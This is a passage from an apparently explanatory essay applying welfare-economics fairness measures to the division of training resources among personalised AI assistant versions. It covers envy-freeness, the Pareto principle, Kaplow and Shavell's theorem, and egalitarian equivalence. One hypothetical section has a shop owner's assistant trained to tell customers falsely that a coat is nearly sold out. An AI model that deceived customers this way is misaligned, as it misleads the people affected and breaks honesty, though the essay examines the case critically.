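The envy test uses people's actual preferences, but only to compare their own version with other people's. If the developer gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 20 units of effort each and leaves the other 40 unused, nobody envies anyone. If the developer instead uses all 100 units and divides them 50–25–25, Ben and Chloe envy Ana. All three would prefer the second division because each gets more, but only the first passes the test.

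The test result also stays the same when every version gets worse, as long as nobody's ranking of the versions changes. The developer can therefore learn from an audit that Chloe would rather have Ana's version, but not that the whole project needs a larger budget.

Most economists would also require Pareto optimality, which rules out the 20–20–20 division because everyone could have more. But this doesn't help the developer choose between imperfect divisions, which are often the only ones available.

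### Objecting to how the system treats other people

Suppose Ben runs an online shop, and his version of the assistant answers his customers. During training, the developer shows him two replies to a customer who is hesitating over a coat. One reply says truthfully that the coat is in stock. The other says that only two are left, although the warehouse is full. Ben prefers the false reply, and his reward model learns to score such replies highly. Ana has never shopped there, but when the developer shows her the same pair, she chooses the truthful reply because she objects to deceiving people.

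Ana's objection to Ben's version of the assistant deceiving people cannot change that version, because her answer trains only her own reward model, which shapes only her version. A resource measure counts the answer as one of her labels, and her share is the same size whether or not Ben's version deceives people. The developer could auction the right to decide what Ben's version says, but Ana would then have to spend her own credits to protect strangers, and anyone else who objected could save theirs and rely on her bid.

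A capability measure can include Ana's objection, because any state of the world can be a goal, including one where Ben's customers hear the truth. But this goal counts no more than any other. If Ana is certain to attain 100 goals and then loses this one, her power falls by less than 0.02 bits, the same as if she could no longer choose a font. The measure does better if the developer includes Ben's customers among the stakeholders, since a customer with false information is less able to get a good deal.

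In the envy test, the objection cancels. Let $v_A$ be the satisfaction Ana gets from using a version herself, and let $d$ be what she loses because Ben's customers hear lies. If this loss is the same whichever version she uses, the test compares

$$v_A(\pi_A)-d\ \ge\ v_A(\pi_B)-d$$

and $d$ makes no difference. The same invariance that removed the arbitrary constant from Chloe's reward model removes Ana's objection to deception.

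Satisfaction can express the objection if the developer asks Ana to rate the whole system, including what it does for Ben. But suppose each person gains 1 point of satisfaction per unit of effort, and the deceptive replies add 15 points for Ben and take 10 from Ana. Without deception, maximin gives everyone 33.3 units and 33.3 points. With deception, it can give Ana 45 units, Ben 20 and Chloe 35, which leaves everyone at 35 points. Maximin therefore keeps the deception and compensates Ana with a better assistant, which may not be what she wants. A satisfaction measure would also count the wishes of someone who wanted other people to be treated badly.

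Standard training methods have a similar limitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aligning a system with one person's rewards assumes "asocial" preferences, and that training methods treat people's judgements about particular norms as their overall preferences. They propose that stakeholders instead agree on standards for each role an AI system plays. For Ben's shop, this means asking whether a sales assistant should ever invent a shortage, rather than which reply people like more. This seems the right way to handle deception. The developer can settle the rule first and then use any of the measures to divide what remains. Setting a standard for every mild preference about other people's assistants, such as Ana's wish that Ben's were more polite, would be excessive.

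### When a measure overrules everyone

In several of these examples, a measure ranks one outcome above another that everyone prefers. This violates the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that any measure that gives weight to something other than people's satisfaction, which they call utility, must sometimes violate this principle.

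Their theorem has two main conditions. The measure must assign a number to every complete description of the world, and the number must be continuous in at least one good, meaning that a very small change in the amount of that good changes the number only slightly. The argument also needs everyone to want more of the good. It then takes three steps:

1. Suppose the measure depends on something besides satisfaction. Then there are two outcomes, $A$ and $B$, that satisfy everyone equally, but the measure rates $A$ higher.
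2. Change $B$ by giving everyone a little more of the good, such as slightly faster answers. Everyone now prefers $B$ to $A$.
3. If the amount is small enough, continuity ensures that the measure still rates $A$ higher, against everyone's wishes.

For a capability measure, $A$ could be an assistant with ten extra abilities that nobody wants. In a reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) list capabilities among the approaches that the theorem rules out for anyone who accepts the Pareto principle. Their other examples include rewarding people on merit and making the punishment fit the crime.

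Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, objected that the theorem applies only to theories that meet conditions such as continuity. A developer could rank systems by average satisfaction and use capabilities only to break exact ties. This rule is not continuous, and it never overrules a unanimous preference. But estimated averages are hardly ever exactly equal, so capabilities would hardly ever affect the ranking. Woo (2018) agrees that the continuity assumption is problematic, and proves the theorem using a weaker condition that stops small errors from becoming large ones. A developer who works with noisy estimates has a practical reason to want that condition too.

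In a comment, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang suggest a more useful way around the theorem. For any given set of preferences, the theorem requires a measure to depend only on how satisfied people are, but the measure can combine their satisfaction differently if their preferences change. Other information, such as information about resources, can therefore help decide how to compare people. Kaplow and Shavell accept this point but consider it irrelevant, because the familiar ideas of fairness they criticise use other information even when preferences stay the same. The point matters a lot to a developer, because the main repair depends on it.

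### A ranking that contradicts itself

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is very general, so it doesn't show how much a developer would have to give up. Fleurbaey and Trannoy start from a much weaker commitment to equality. If one person has more of every resource than another, moving some resources from the richer person to the poorer one should not make things worse, as long as it doesn't reverse which of them is richer. They prove that if even two people have different preferences, this principle conflicts with the Pareto principle.

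Two transfers between Ana and Ben show the conflict. Let $x$ be a person's labels and $y$ their compute. Ana's satisfaction is $3x+y$ and Ben's is $x+3y$, which are the values from the auction multiplied by four.

| Division | Ana's labels and compute | Ben's labels and compute | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4, 2 | 3.8, 1.8 | 14 | 9.2 |
| D2 | 3.9, 1.9 | 3.9, 1.9 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
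| D3 | 4.4, 0.4 | 6, 1.2 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| D4 | 4.5, 0.5 | 5.9, 1.1 | 14 | 9.2 |

In D1, Ana has more of both resources than Ben. Moving 0.1 of each to Ben gives D2, where their shares are equal. In D3, Ben has more of both, and moving 0.1 of each to Ana gives D4. Anyone who wants more equal resources would approve of both transfers, so D2 is better than D1 and D4 is better than D3.

But Ana and Ben are each exactly as satisfied in D2 as in D3, and in D4 as in D1. If the ranking respects their indifference, D2 is better than D1, D1 is as good as D4, D4 is better than D3, and D3 is as good as D2, so D2 would have to be better than itself.

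A small change removes the reliance on indifference. Suppose D3 gives Ana 4.4 labels and 0.42 compute, and gives Ben 6.02 labels and 1.2 compute. Suppose also that Ben gives Ana 0.08 labels and 0.12 compute. Both now strictly prefer D3 to D2 and D1 to D4.

With these figures, a developer who approves one change at a time could end up back at the division they started from. The developer moves from D1 to D2 for equality, from D2 to D3 because both people want it, from D3 to D4 for equality, and from D4 back to D1 because both people want it. Always giving one principle priority doesn't help, because the two principles never conflict on any single step. The developer could avoid the cycle by valuing the shares at fixed prices, for example counting labels and compute equally, and ranking divisions by the less valuable share. D3 then comes last, so the developer would have to refuse the move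 from D2 to D3 that both people want.

The earlier example with 100 units of effort did not have this conflict, because it had only one resource and everyone wanted more of it. The conflict also disappears with two people if the total amount of each resource is fixed, but D3 has 2.6 more labels and 2.2 fewer units of compute than D1. With three people, the conflict returns even when the totals are fixed. Suppose a third person finds 2.6 labels exactly as useful as 2.2 units of compute. Giving that person 2.6 fewer labels and 2.2 more units of compute in D3 than in D1 makes the totals equal without changing how useful the share is to them, so the same circle results.

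Replacing the transfer principle with one based on envy doesn't help. Fleurbaey and Trannoy consider the rule that a transfer is good if the recipient envies the giver and the giver doesn't envy the recipient. This rule covers every transfer that the original principle covers and some others, so it leads to the same contradiction.

The equal-budget market can still be used to reach a division, because its result is both envy-free and Pareto optimal. The difficulty comes when the developer has to rank divisions that lack one or both of these properties, such as the results of two training runs.

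### Rating shares against a reference bundle

Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed the main repair, egalitarian equivalence, in 1978. The developer chooses a reference bundle $r$ containing some amount of every resource, and asks each person what fraction of it would be exactly as good for them as their own share. For person $i$ with share $x_i$, this fraction is the number $\lambda_i$ for which

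$$u_i(\lambda_i r)=u_i(x_i)$$

A division is egalitarian-equivalent if everyone's fraction is the same. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet later developed ways of ranking all divisions, including unequal and wasteful ones. One simple ranking applies maximin to the fractions.

The reference bundle here is 10 labels and 10 units of compute. Ana values the whole bundle at $3\times10+10=40$ and her share in D1 at 14, so her fraction is 35%. Ben also values the whole bundle at 40 and his share in D1 at 9.2, so his fraction is 23%. In D2 and D3, Ana's fraction is 34% and Ben's is 24%. In D4, their fractions are the same as in D1.

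The lowest fraction is therefore 24% in D2 and D3, and 23% in D1 and D4. Under this ranking, the transfer from Ana to Ben is an improvement and the transfer from Ben to Ana is not. The ranking avoids the contradiction because it doesn't count Ben as better off than Ana in D3. He has more of both resources, but most of what he has is labels, which are worth little to him.

This method can express some of what a count of resources cannot. If Ana has all the compute and Ben all the labels, each has a fraction of 25%, which rises to 75% after the swap. The method also never selects a division when everyone prefers another, because the preferred division would raise every fraction, including the lowest. For given preferences, each person's fraction depends only on how satisfied that person is, so the method falls within the exception that Kaplow and Shavell's critics pointed out. Fleurbaey and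 Mongin (2005) link the method to the social welfare function that the economist Paul Samuelson sketched decades earlier.

The method still doesn't reward expensive tastes. If Chloe gets a quarter as much as Ana from everything, the fraction is unchanged because her share and the reference bundle are both worth a quarter as much to her. For the same reason, the method gives her nothing extra if her language has little training data. The developer could change this by including her circumstances in the reference, and asking how much effort would be as good as her share if her language had as much text as English. She would say that her 33.3 units are worth only 8.3. Equalising the fractions would give her 66.7 units, more than the 50 she got from the insurance scheme. The Chloe who likes polished prose would still get 33.3, since her tastes would be the same in the reference situation. But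 the developer couldn't learn the equivalent amount from comparisons between existing versions, because the reference situation is imaginary, and people who understate the amount would get more.

### Envy and the choice of reference

An egalitarian-equivalent division can cause envy. Suppose the developer has 13 labels and 13 units of compute. Ana can use only labels, Ben's satisfaction is $x+3y$ as before, and Chloe values the two resources equally. If the reference bundle contains everything, the best division is

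| | Labels | Compute | Fraction of the reference bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0 | 6/13 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 24/52 = 6/13 |
| Chloe | 7 | 5 | 12/26 = 6/13 |

Chloe has more of both resources than Ana, and Ana envies her. The method still treats them as equally well off because compute is worthless to Ana, so 6 labels are as good to her as the reference bundle of 6 labels and 6 units of compute. Equal budgets would give Ana 8.7 labels and Chloe 8.7 units in total, and nobody would envy anyone.

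Fleurbaey and Trannoy offer a related method that prevents the worst of this. They consider efficient ways of dividing multiples of a reference stock of resources, excluding divisions in which one person has less than another. They rate a division by the largest multiple that could be divided this way without making anyone better off than under the division being rated. The ranking respects unanimous strict preferences. It also puts efficient divisions without such inequalities at the top, but only when the available resources are in the same proportions as the reference stock. They prove that no ranking can do both for every combination of resources.

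Someone therefore has to choose the reference, and that choice can determine who counts as worse off. Suppose the developer replaces the bundle of 10 labels and 10 units of compute with one of 20 labels and 4 units of compute.

| Division | Ana and Ben's fractions, reference 10 and 10 | Ana and Ben's fractions, reference 20 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 35%, 23% | 21.9%, 28.8% |
| D2 | 34%, 24% | 21.3%, 30% |
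| D3 | 34%, 24% | 21.3%, 30% |
| D4 | 35%, 23% | 21.9%, 28.8% |

Ana values the new bundle at 64 and Ben values it at 32, so the same share counts as smaller for her and larger for him. Ana is now the worse-off person in every division, so the ranking rejects the transfer from Ana to Ben and approves the transfer from Ben to Ana, the reverse of its earlier results.

Neither bundle is objectively correct. The total available resources are a natural choice, but that total often reflects earlier decisions, such as how many annotators the developer hired. It may also change between training runs, and the developer needs a single reference to compare runs. Choosing the bundle resembles choosing the zero point for satisfaction, but has the advantage that everyone can see the bundle and argue about it.

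### The case for keeping satisfaction

People who think welfare is what matters will attribute these difficulties to measuring the means instead of the end. If everyone prefers D3 to D2, choosing D2 for the sake of equal resources doesn't benefit anyone, including the poorer person. They can also point out that satisfaction is the only measure in the opening table that can change in every row.

A developer who mainly worries about expensive tastes could keep satisfaction as the measure and still avoid maximin's generosity to people who are hard to please. The power mean with exponent zero isn't affected by Chloe's low return and never overrules a preference that everyone shares. Its drawbacks, described earlier, are that it needs a zero point for each person and does nothing extra for a neglected language.

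The more serious problem is that the argument concerns people's actual welfare, whereas training methods use ratings and reward model scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that combining people's reported preferences may not track their welfare. If Chloe's reward model is wrong, a rule that maximises her score can choose an outcome that she and everyone else would reject, so satisfaction scores don't guarantee respect for unanimity.

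Fleurbaey and Trannoy describe two situations where it is reasonable to compare resources without considering preferences. In one, there is no reliable information about preferences, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it. In the other, the information exists but using it would be wrong. For example, a black market in kidneys shows how little poor people will accept for a kidney, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt that we should want to consider this when judging welfare. Adaptive preferences are a similar case, since a user's high rating of a low-quality assistant may be honest and still be a bad guide to what that user should get.

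How often unanimity matters also depends on the system. With a million users and one shared model, somebody will almost always prefer the old version, so the Pareto principle rarely applies. With personalised versions, a change may affect only Ana and Ben, so a developer could easily refuse something that both of them want and nobody else minds. The developer can check for this without satisfaction scores by showing Ana and Ben the alternatives before making a transfer for the sake of equality, and asking which each prefers.
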